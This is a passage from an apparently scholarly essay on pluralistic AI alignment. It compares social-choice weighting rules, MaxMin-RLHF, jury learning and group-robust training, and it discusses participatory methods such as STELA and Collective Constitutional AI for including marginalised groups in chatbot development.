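The agreement is weaker where people disagree about which facts are settled. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about sources and how to interpret them. If police report that a man resisted arrest and three neighbours say he didn't, the dispute is about which source to believe. A critic would say that people have long trusted official reports too much, and a defender of impartiality could agree if shown how often such reports had proved false.

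Both camps also favour disclosure. Fisher and colleagues would label slanted answers, and Ratto and colleagues would show where each perspective came from. The persuasion experiments suggest that disclosure alone won't protect users, but it lets journalists and rival groups challenge a developer's choices. Disclosure may also reduce trust less than developers fear. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a notice that AI companies try to correct biases in general reduced persuasion significantly less than the warnings about the opposing party did.

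Many people on both sides accept open advocacy. Stray and colleagues grant that there are good arguments for building AI for activism, and mention research on "insider-partial" mediators, who can help resolve a conflict even though they belong to one side of it. A tenants' union or a disability organisation could run a chatbot that argues its members' case, as long as users know whose it is.

The remaining case is a general-purpose chatbot whose user hasn't asked for anyone's side. Defenders of neutrality have little reason to object if it adds missing views, attributes them and gives relevant experience due weight, since all of this is compatible with impartiality. The disagreement is over whether it should lead with the views of those who have most to lose. The case for doing so is good where the stakes are plainly unequal, as with the station ramps. It is much weaker on police funding,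 where the same neighbourhoods may suffer whichever way the city decides.

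## Weighting schemes that protect smaller or weaker groups

During training, a developer can also respond to inequality between groups by changing how much each group's judgments count. Most rules for doing this come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

### Five rules and one decision

Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people speak the national language (group A) and 20 per cent speak a minority language (group B). A chatbot's developer is choosing how it should respond when people ask which language schools should teach in. R1 recommends the national language everywhere, R2 recommends teaching in both, and R3 recommends the minority language wherever its speakers live. The table gives each response's utility, a score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the average member of each group.

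| Response | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 10 | 0 |
| **R2** | 7 | 6 |
| **R3** | 2 | 9 |

The developer could combine these utilities in several ways:

- **Population weights** count each person equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. R1 scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- **Equal group weights** average the groups' utilities and ignore their sizes.
- **Maximin** scores a response by the utility of the group it serves worst.
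- **Nash welfare**, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the utilities instead of adding them.
- **A multiplier** starts from population weights but counts each member of one group *k* times.

| Rule | R1 | R2 | R3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population weights** | 8.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 | R1 |
| **Equal group weights** | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | R2 |
| **Maximin** | 0 | 6 | 2 | R2 |
| **Nash welfare** | 0 | 42 | 18 | R2 |

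Multiplying utilities favours responses that spread benefits evenly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding ranks the two equally, while Nash welfare ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Nash welfare still allows some trade-offs that maximin forbids. If a fourth response gave A 10 and B 5, maximin would select R2 instead, because B gets one point more from R2, but Nash welfare would select the fourth response because its product is 50, compared with 42 for R2.

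If the developer counts each member of B *k* times, R1 scores 8, R2 scores 5.6 + 1.2*k*, and R3 scores 1.6 + 1.8*k*. R1 wins when *k* is below 2, R2 wins when it is between 2 and about 6.7, and R3 wins above that. A value of 1 gives each person equal weight, and 4 gives the two groups equal weight. Someone who thinks decades of suppressing B's language call for a value of 8 would get R3. The right value depends on what the country owes to B, which no calculation can show.

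But people can choose the same response without agreeing on an exact value of *k*. Anyone who wants *k* to be 3, 4 or 6 will choose R2, so a developer could publish the range of *k* for which a response wins and let critics argue about whether the right value lies outside it.

### Learning the groups' preferences

Developers don't know people's utilities, so they have to estimate them from raters' choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for doing this and then applies maximin.

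They begin with a theorem about ordinary RLHF with a single pooled reward model. Let a group's loss be the difference between the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone and the reward it gets from the pooled model. They prove that

loss ≥ *C* × *ε* × (1 − *η*),

where *η* is the group's share of the feedback, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *C* is a positive number that depends on the model and the training settings. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth, 1 − *η* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the smallest possible loss rises by 80 per cent.

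Chakraborty and colleagues call this theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It explains why small, distinctive groups do badly when developers pool their choices with everyone else's. But the theorem compares the pooled model with one made for a single group. MaxMin-RLHF also produces one model for everybody, so it too will fall short of some group's ideal whenever preferences conflict.

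The method works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and sets up a reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. The algorithm retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, then repeats step 2 until the groups settle.
4. The developer estimates how much reward each group gets from the current language model, and finds the group that gets least.
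5. Training adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, and the process returns to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique for finding hidden groups in data. Steps 4 and 5 look for the model *π* that maximises

min<sub>*u*</sub> *F*<sub>*u*</sub>(*π*) − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *F*<sub>*u*</sub>(*π*) is group *u*'s average reward. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

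In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated raters, 80 per cent of whom preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent short ones. Training on the pooled preferences produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were easy to satisfy together because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone. In the language example, no response could satisfy both groups so fully.

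In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large and to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

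| Simulated group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, groups equal | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1, majority** | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| **Pair 1, minority** | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| **Pair 2, majority** | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| **Pair 2, minority** | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| **Pair 3, majority** | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| **Pair 3, minority** | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the minorities and left the majorities no worse off than either pooled model shown. But it apparently learned from equal numbers of simulated users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled model trained on equal groups. Against that model, its advantage for the minorities shrinks to 2 to 8 points, measured on only 50 prompts.

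More recent work, such as Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation and Brodkey and colleagues' guarantees for each group, is mostly theoretical or based on simulated raters, so it doesn't show how real groups would fare.

Halpern and colleagues also report that maximin and Nash welfare need more than one comparison per rater. With only one, an evenly split population looks the same as an indifferent one, although the two rules would treat these populations differently. If each rater compares two similar pairs of answers, committed raters will nearly always favour the same side twice, while indifferent raters will do so only about half the time. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. The rules can't be used with public datasets that don't record which choices came from the same person.

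### Letting the developer choose a jury

In *jury learning*, the developer directly decides whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built the method for classifiers that detect toxic comments (*Jury Learning*, 2022), and Sorensen and colleagues propose a "jury" of raters based on the same idea.

The system first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men, a third of them Black. The system draws annotators who fit that description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and takes the median result, so that one unusual draw doesn't decide the outcome.

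Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose 12-person juries, and could analyse 16 of them. Compared with the original dataset's annotators, who were 74 per cent White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries reversed about 14 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than average. Their system predicted the chosen jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier, on a scale where 1 means "slightly toxic".

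These results show that the composition of the panel matters, but not that the new decisions were better. Greatly increasing a small group's share also means relying on few people. Some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop those requests. Even when the dataset has enough people, all 100 juries may include the same few non-binary annotators.

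Unlike maximin, jury learning lets the developer favour a group for a stated reason. Ten of the moderators gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But a developer could also seat racists on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model would be racist. They also don't expect juries to change existing power structures much. The company still picks the jury and decides what to do with its verdicts.

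### Giving more weight to the group with the largest error

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the error for whichever group the model currently fits worst. They train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In simplified form, each round updates a group's weight *w*<sub>*g*</sub> by

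*w*<sub>*g*</sub> ← *w*<sub>*g*</sub>*e*<sup>*sL*<sub>*g*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*e*<sup>*sL*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>,

where *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the model's error on that group and *s* sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their errors are 0.9 and 0.5, and *s* is 1. The first group's weight rises to 0.60 after one round. If the errors stayed the same, it would reach 0.88 after five.

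Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error of a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The researchers acknowledge that the method helps little when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn, and that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance. They suggest a setting that trades off worst-case against average performance, which the developer also has to choose.

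The experiment also shows that a group can have high error without being disadvantaged. The method raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries. Japan is rich and supplied more questions than any other country in the test. The model predicted Japanese answers poorly, but that doesn't mean anyone had marginalised the Japanese.

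A group that disagrees internally can also look badly served. If its members split evenly on every question, no model can bring the average error on their choices below about 0.69, compared with about 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The method could keep adding weight to the divided group even when it can't serve that group any better.

The training data also used each country's most popular survey answer as the correct one. A method that protects countries from one another can therefore train a model to ignore the minorities within them.

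### Weighting by expertise and equity

Ratto and colleagues propose position-weighted aggregation, which takes power into account by weighting views according to expertise, equity and institutional role as well as prevalence. In their example of a system that recommends policy, policymakers, experts and affected communities would each be represented, and users could see the weights. They acknowledge that these weights are policy choices that statistics alone can't determine.

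The proposal has no formula and nobody has tested it, so the result depends heavily on how a developer fills in the details. In the language example, suppose the developer counts B's members 50 per cent more because they know how schools treat their children, and another 50 per cent more on grounds of equity. R1 and R2 tie if the developer adds the two bonuses, which makes *k* 2, but R2 wins if the developer multiplies them, which makes *k* 2.25.

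The criteria may also work against each other. People with recognised expertise and institutional authority usually have power already, so giving weight to those criteria could cancel out the correction for equity. In the same paper's example of a patient with chronic pain, clinical risk may take priority, the patient's burdens help determine the choice among acceptable options, and the clinic's existing policies limit those options. This is sensible for a scheduling assistant, which can't create appointments. But if the patient's main complaint is about the clinic's policies, giving the patient's view more weight won't change the recommendation.

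### When the protected group is powerful or hateful

Population weights, equal group weights, maximin and Nash welfare do not use information about power. If group B were a small landowning elite with the same utilities as the linguistic minority, maximin and Nash welfare would still choose R2. If group A were an oppressed majority and group B the minority that ruled it, as under apartheid, moving from R1 to R2 would make the oppressed group worse off and its rulers better off.

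A hate group can gain even more from these rules. Suppose a user asks about an ethnic minority, and three groups rate three possible answers.

| Answer | Majority | Ethnic minority | Hate group | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Respectful** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Evasive** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Hostile** | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Maximin chooses the evasive answer. Nash welfare does too, because it multiplies the groups' scores, and the hate group's zero makes the respectful answer's total zero. Even a hate group with only a dozen members can therefore block the answer everyone else wants, though it doesn't get its own preferred answer. Equal group weights would choose the respectful answer here, by an average of 6 to 4.

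One remedy is to exclude some demands before weighting the rest. Ratto and colleagues would use explicit safety and rights-based limits, and record which claims a system excluded and why. This keeps a hate group from blocking a respectful answer, but the main moral judgments are then made in setting the limits, which the weighting rule can't supply.

Maximin can also overlook a group that really is badly off. If speakers of the minority language had learned to expect nothing from schools, they might rate the three responses 8, 9 and 9. The lowest utilities would then be 8 for R1, 7 for R2 and 2 for R3, so maximin would choose R1. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the opposite problem, in which people with "expensive tastes" are hard to satisfy and so appear to deserve more. A rule based only on people's satisfaction therefore favours demanding groups over resigned ones.

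Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst off, avoided much of this by identifying them through measures such as income, rights and opportunities. A developer could likewise use evidence from outside the ratings to decide which groups are disadvantaged, and apply maximin only to those groups. But the developer would then have to make contested comparisons of power, and maximin was attractive because it avoided them.

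### Splitting, merging and rescaling groups

The results also depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups, even if nobody's opinions change. Under equal group weights, dividing B into two dialect groups with identical opinions makes R3 win, with an average of 6.7 to R2's 6.3. Dividing A into three regions instead makes R1 win, by 7.5 to 6.75.

Copying a group makes no difference to maximin, but dividing a group that disagrees internally can change which response wins. Suppose a quarter of B, or 5 per cent of the population, regards bilingual schools as a threat to its language and gives R2 a utility of 0, while the rest of B gives it 8. B's average is still 6. If the developer treats the 5 per cent as a separate group, R2's lowest utility falls to 0 and R3 wins with a lowest utility of 2, although it would serve 80 per cent of the population badly. If every individual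 counted as a group, one person who was firmly opposed to a response could rule it out, even if everyone else liked it.

Social choice theorists have studied a similar problem with options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, imagine a vote in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant count as separate options and its supporters divide evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins because it has the most first choices. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of reward learning that resists this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which requires a measure of how alike two answers are. Applying this to groups would require someone to judge how alike two peoples are, which is much more sensitive.

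Utilities learned from choices also have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of B's scores would not change the choices it predicts. But B's utilities would become 10, 16 and 19, and maximin would choose R1, because the groups would tie at 10 under R1 and A would be the worse-served group under every other response. To prevent this, a developer has to put the groups on a common scale.

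One way is to score each group's least favourite response 0 and its favourite 1. In the language example, this gives R2 again. But a group that hardly cares which response it gets would then count as having as much at stake as a group whose language may disappear.

### Exaggeration and false accounts

Raters who know that a developer protects the worst-off group have a reason to appear worse off than they are. If B's members want R3, they can give R2 a 1 instead of a 6, and R3 then wins under equal group weights, maximin and Nash welfare. Nash welfare resists one kind of exaggeration. If B's members divide all their scores by four, every product is also divided by four and the ranking stays the same, whereas under maximin R3 would win.

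Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with three raters whose honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. The first rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether or not that rater lies. But the median also ignores minorities. In the language example, the median person belongs to A and gives R1 a 10, so B has no influence under the rule that best resists exaggeration.

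False accounts are another risk when raters work online. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on "false-name-proof" rules, under which nobody gains by taking part several times. Maximin over learned groups seems especially vulnerable, because the algorithm could classify a few dozen accounts that always vote together as a distinct group, which maximin would then protect as much as any other.

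### Whether developers can know the groups

The group-robust method requires each rater's group label, and it adds the group to the prompt, so the trained model needs the label too. Jury learning requires the annotators' traits. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private details such as sexual orientation, even though they can be important for composing a varied jury. People in countries that punish homosexuality have good reason to withhold this information, and European Union law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, sexual orientation and political opinions. In Rwanda in 1994, identity cards that recorded ethnicity helped killers find Tutsi victims.

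MaxMin-RLHF avoids labels by grouping people who make similar choices. In its simulated test, the algorithm sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. Ali and colleagues' finding of wide disagreement within social groups suggests that real raters are harder to sort. The groups an algorithm finds may also be unrelated to oppression. It might separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, with the linguistic minority spread across both groups. A developer who wants to correct for power differences needs to know something about people's circumstances, and the people in the weakest position may have the most to fear from revealing them.

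### What an explicit rule adds

Social choice theorists can accept that every scheme has defects, because developers who use ordinary RLHF also choose a rule for combining people's preferences, even if they seldom state it. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form" of aggregation. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

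Their alternative separates prediction from aggregation. A model first predicts how each of *N* people, chosen to represent those the system affects, would rate an answer. An explicit function then combines the predictions:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*), …, *r*<sub>*N*</sub>(*x*, *y*)).

The developer can make *W* an average, a minimum, a product or a weighted sum, and change it without collecting new ratings. Giving some people extra weight violates anonymity, the democratic principle that swapping two voters' ballots should not affect the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that principle should apply to AI, since some raters have more experience and others may have copied one another.

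Publishing *W* lets outsiders dispute it. If the developer of the school chatbot announced that it counted speakers of the minority language three times, members of A could object to the number, and members of B could ask why it wasn't five. Gordon and colleagues suggest a procedure modelled on the Batson challenge, in which a party to a US trial can object that the other side removed jurors for an impermissible reason. They also want developers to publish a version of the tool that anyone can use to see how different juries would decide.

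A stated multiplier is preferable to maximin in some cases because it shows the moral judgment as a number that people can object to. Maximin can look impartial even though its result depends on how the developer defined the groups and scaled their utilities. But the right to object does little good if the company can ignore objections. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* treats aggregation as only one of five matters to examine, alongside criteria, origin, measurement and legitimacy, and argues that methods described as collective can still fall short of democratic legitimacy. Speakers of the minority language might accept a multiplier of three and still complain that nobody consulted them when the developer wrote R1, R2 and R3.

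## Including marginalised people in building the system

The developer of the school chatbot could address that complaint by asking speakers of the minority language to help write the responses. Such participation can give people very little control or a great deal. The US policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made this point about city planning in 1969, when she ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. She wrote that if participation does not redistribute power, it is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She put consultation on only the fourth of eight rungs, because officials who ask people for their views need not act on them.

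Participation in AI development also ranges from less control to more:

| Form of participation | What participants decide | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiting more raters** | Which answer is better | The questions, the answers and how to combine the choices |
| **Asking raters for their position and reasons** | What they say lies behind a judgment | Whether to use the reasons |
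| **Community workshops** | What is wrong with a chatbot's answers | The examples, the wording of the rules and whether to train on them |
| **Public constitution-writing** | Which principles to propose and support | The scope, the selection rule and whether products follow the result |
| **Community-owned data and models** | What to collect, how to train and whom to license | Whether to use the community's version |
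| **A power to veto or withdraw** | Whether a use goes ahead or continues | What to offer instead |

### Raters who explain where they judge from

Recruiting more raters from a marginalised group can correct under-sampling, but if raters only choose between two answers, the developer doesn't learn their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a way to record these reasons. They paid 30 crowd workers £9 an hour for a task that took 32 minutes on average. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two texts, an advertisement for a secretary's job and one for a luxury skincare product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair and said which parts of their identity had shaped each reaction. Five also gave interviews.

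Which part of a person's identity mattered depended on the text. One Black woman responded to the job advertisement as a woman and to the skincare advertisement as a Black person, a difference that a fixed demographic label would not have captured. Another first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

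A rater's reasons can also change what the rating means. A third Black woman said the skincare advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. If she had given only a high score, a developer might have taken it as simple approval, when it may have reflected an adaptive preference.

However, the people with the most to say about discrimination may also have the most painful memories. One man said thinking about his childhood could make him emotional. Other workers wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to hold back. The researchers also excluded two people who answered in Spanish, whose responses they could not reliably interpret. They did not train a model on the annotations, so it is unclear whether such reasons would improve a chatbot's answers. A developer could also collect the reasons and then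 ignore them.

### Community workshops

Workshops let people criticise a chatbot's answers in their own words. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, describe eight online focus groups that Google DeepMind held between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants lived in the United States and joined groups for women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian people. Each received $150 for about two hours. The process had four stages:

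1. Experts on online abuse listed common kinds of harmful speech about each group. The researchers used one chatbot to provoke another into producing examples, and chose those that they expected to be ambiguous.
2. Participants rated how appropriate each reply was, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When someone said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental.
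4. Outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

In one example, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years in industry mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant worried that this answer could discourage someone from applying to university. In another example, the chatbot says African Americans are underrepresented in technology because socio-economic factors give them less access to computers. One participant said this was only partly correct, because state administrations don't provide the same services to Black schools.

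The workshops produced 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared these with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Rules against harmful content made up 11 per cent of the community set and between 30 and 73 per cent of the developers' sets. The method may partly explain this difference. The researchers had left out the most toxic examples to spare participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against such content.

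Rules about impartiality made up 21 per cent of the community set and at most 4 per cent of any developer's. This counts against some critics' assumption that marginalised people want AI to take their side. But the participants objected to chatbots that treat one culture as the norm, which is close to what Young calls cultural imperialism. Under one of their rules, a chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues and note clearly if one side has a much stronger factual basis. They evidently wanted an existing bias removed. The sessions were about harmful speech, so they don't show whether participants would also want a chatbot to put their group's view first.

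Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not have to reach agreement and did not propose the rules. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that members of the public had chosen. They used Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human ratings with a written list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a language model compares answers and picks the one that better fits a principle.

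Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, the larger with about 65 per cent of them. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by its **group-aware consensus**:

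GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A, *s*) × *P*(agree | group B, *s*).

They kept the highest-scoring statements, in effect those above 0.723. If both groups supported a statement equally, it needed about 85 per cent support in each. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller would have scored 0.665 and failed, although about 86 per cent of all participants would have agreed with it. An ordinary majority was therefore not enough, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

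This rule protects groups of people who vote alike, but a marginalised group may not be one of them. Suppose such a group makes up 5 per cent of each opinion group and unanimously rejects a principle that 95 per cent of everyone else supports. The principle scores about 0.81 and passes. If the same people urgently want a principle that only 70 per cent of the others support, it scores about 0.51 and fails. A group this small can add only principles that most other people already accept.

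The public constitution included an instruction to prefer answers that were understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, while Anthropic's own constitution had no specific focus on accessibility.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. On a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The cause is less certain, because the public model also seemed to decline political questions more often. A general tendency to decline would lower its bias score, since "can't tell" is the right answer on that test. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular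 principle.

The experiment also cannot show whether marginalised participants liked the result. The survey company's tools did not allow sampling by race, and the researchers chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. They also invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read about it. But Ziems and colleagues point out that language models can also affect people who never use them, such as patients whose doctors use one to write notes.

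According to the instructions, participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries and said it had changed some of its rules for model behaviour where respondents disagreed with them. Each company decided which results to use.

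Researchers have also involved communities in testing. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots that combines data collected by community members with the views of medical and other specialists. Developers train models to raise benchmark scores, so people who help define a good score could have more influence than people who rate individual answers, if developers choose to use the benchmark.

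### Why inclusion may leave control where it was

Oriane Peter and Kate Devlin argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that projects like these do not change who is in charge. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model learns many conflicting views from its training text, and alignment determines which of them it repeats.
2. Companies control alignment because they decide what counts as helpful or harmful.
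3. A company that consults marginalised people can still decide whether to use what they say.
4. So consultation can improve a model without reducing the company's control over it.

They base this partly on Foucault, who held that powerful institutions produce knowledge that makes their power seem normal. They also cite Meg Young and colleagues, who warn that public participation can give large companies "a degree of political legitimacy" while the models stay centralised.

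Step 3 is the weakest, because a law or contract could oblige a company to follow the result. Even a public promise would make the result harder to ignore. But neither DeepMind nor Anthropic appears to have bound itself in this way, so the argument applies to both trials.

Peter and Devlin want alignment to have three features. **Context** means settling who will use a system, and for what, before deciding whose values it should follow. **Pluralism** means letting conflicting views remain instead of forcing a consensus. **Participation** means giving affected people real influence over the design. They apply these ideas to two imaginary systems, which need very different arrangements.

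The first is a chatbot that helps citizens compare parties before an election. Peter and Devlin fear that private companies, often foreign ones, will take over the job of informing voters. They propose that public institutions or civil society groups run the chatbot instead. It would draw on an agreed set of sources and present a range of political positions, as under Overton pluralism. The uniformity that RLHF produces could be useful here, because voters should get consistent information. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design the chatbot, and a central authority could settle disputes they failed to resolve. Peter and Devlin reject separate chatbots for each party because these might become echo chambers.

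This plan would move power from companies to public institutions, which may not help people whom those institutions already neglect. If the parties agree on the sources, positions that no party holds could be left out. Immigrants without a vote would have little influence on the parties, and a government could pressure the central authority.

The second system writes dialogue for characters in video games, which often portray marginalised groups as stereotypes. Peter and Devlin propose that each community train its own version of how the model portrays it, using the small add-on corrections that Varshney recommends. The community would license this version to game studios and could revoke the licence if it objected to a storyline. Communities would not have to agree with one another, and members who disliked their community's version could make their own.

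Keeping each community's contribution separate makes it practical for a community to withdraw. Once a developer has pooled raters' choices in one reward model, removing a group's influence usually means retraining the model, but a studio can stop using a community's add-on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a related design, Modular Pluralism, which connects small community models to a general one, so developers can add a community without retraining the general model.

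However, the freedom to form subgroups weakens the power to withdraw. If an Indigenous organisation revoked its licence over a storyline, the studio could license a version from a rival faction or go back to the general model and its stereotypes. To prevent this, a law or an industry agreement would have to require the community's consent for any portrayal. Someone would then have to decide who can consent for the whole community.

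Peter and Devlin accept that many communities lack the money, time and expertise to train a model. They also think communities advocating violence should not get a platform, so the studio would keep some control. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, adds that a model's original training text limits what later alignment can change, and that serving a large audience is expensive.

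Neither system has been built, but communities have run smaller projects. In 2020 Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, published machine-translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. Māori organisations that practise data sovereignty license data on their own terms.

### What group representation requires

Political theorists have debated similar questions about parliaments. In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Anne Phillips asks why it should matter who the representatives are if they hold the right opinions. One of her answers is that representatives must use their own judgment on issues that nobody raised at the election, and a parliament with few women may overlook things that one with more women would notice.

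AI developers make many such unplanned decisions. A team can use a survey to learn what disabled people think of its draft rules, but not what a disabled colleague would have said when the team chose the examples. Phillips thinks that a group's concerns are more likely, but not certain, to come up when its members are present. She does not claim that people who share an identity share opinions. Elite capture is one reason why a group's concerns may not come up even when some of its members are present.

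Young asked for more than presence. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she proposed that oppressed groups should have:

- public resources to organise and work out their own view
- a chance to make policy proposals, which decision-makers must show that they have considered
- a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive policy for women or land use on American Indian reservations.

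STELA met none of these conditions. Participants spent 90 minutes together, identified by code letters, and the process gave them no way to organise afterwards. Researchers wrote the rules, and DeepMind did not have to respond to them. Young later described representation as a relationship in which a group authorises people to speak for it and can hold them to account. An outside company recruited STELA's participants, and no community had chosen them. This is normal for a research study, but it means a developer could not cite the resulting rules as evidence of a community's consent.

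A group veto is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's answers affect almost every group, so if each group could veto whatever affected it, any one of them might block the whole system. Members of a group also disagree with each other, as women do about reproductive policy, so someone would have to decide who could use the group's veto. A veto would work better for a narrow system, such as one that assesses disabled people's claims for benefits, though claimants would still need a fair way to decide whether to use it.

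### Participation-washing

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive but exploit people's work or give them no real influence. Their paper, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), argues that much of what developers call participation is work or consultation.

The complaint about work applies most clearly to people who don't know they are taking part. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing appears in training data never agreed to its use. Paid raters may also have to redo rejected tasks for free. A developer can fix this with better pay, and STELA's $75 an hour was generous for such work. But the payment gave participants no say over whether DeepMind used the rules.

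Tokenism is harder to correct. A company might invite two disabled people to a workshop and later cite their attendance as if disabled people had approved the product. Inviting more disabled people would not solve this if the company still chose whom to invite and which comments to publish.

Defenders of consultation can answer that people can benefit from being consulted without having control. If the bias results hold up, disabled users of the public model were better off even though disabled people had no veto over it. Control also takes time and effort, and some of the crowd workers in *Label from Somewhere* chose to say very little. A parent caring for a disabled child may care more about having a chatbot that works than about having a seat on its board. Peter and Devlin's own voter-advice system would not give participants full ownership, and they report that other researchers on participation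 decline to rank its forms.

Community control can also harm other people. Bergman and colleagues consulted experts who found tensions between some community preferences and human rights or legal standards. They conclude that developers may sometimes have to defer to experts, although this makes the process less participatory.

These are good reasons to keep consultation, but they don't justify calling it shared decision-making. A developer could avoid much of the criticism by telling participants in advance who will make the final decision and explaining afterwards which proposals it rejected and why.

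### How to tell whether power has shifted

The clearest evidence would be a documented change that the developer did not want. Anthropic's adoption of the disability principle shows that participants influenced a product, but the company had little apparent reason to resist it. An outside auditor could check whose preferences prevailed, as Dahl did in New Haven:

1. Before the project starts, the developer gives the auditor a record of what it plans to do.
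2. It also commits to a rule for acting on participants' decisions.
3. Participants decide which issues to raise and what they want done.
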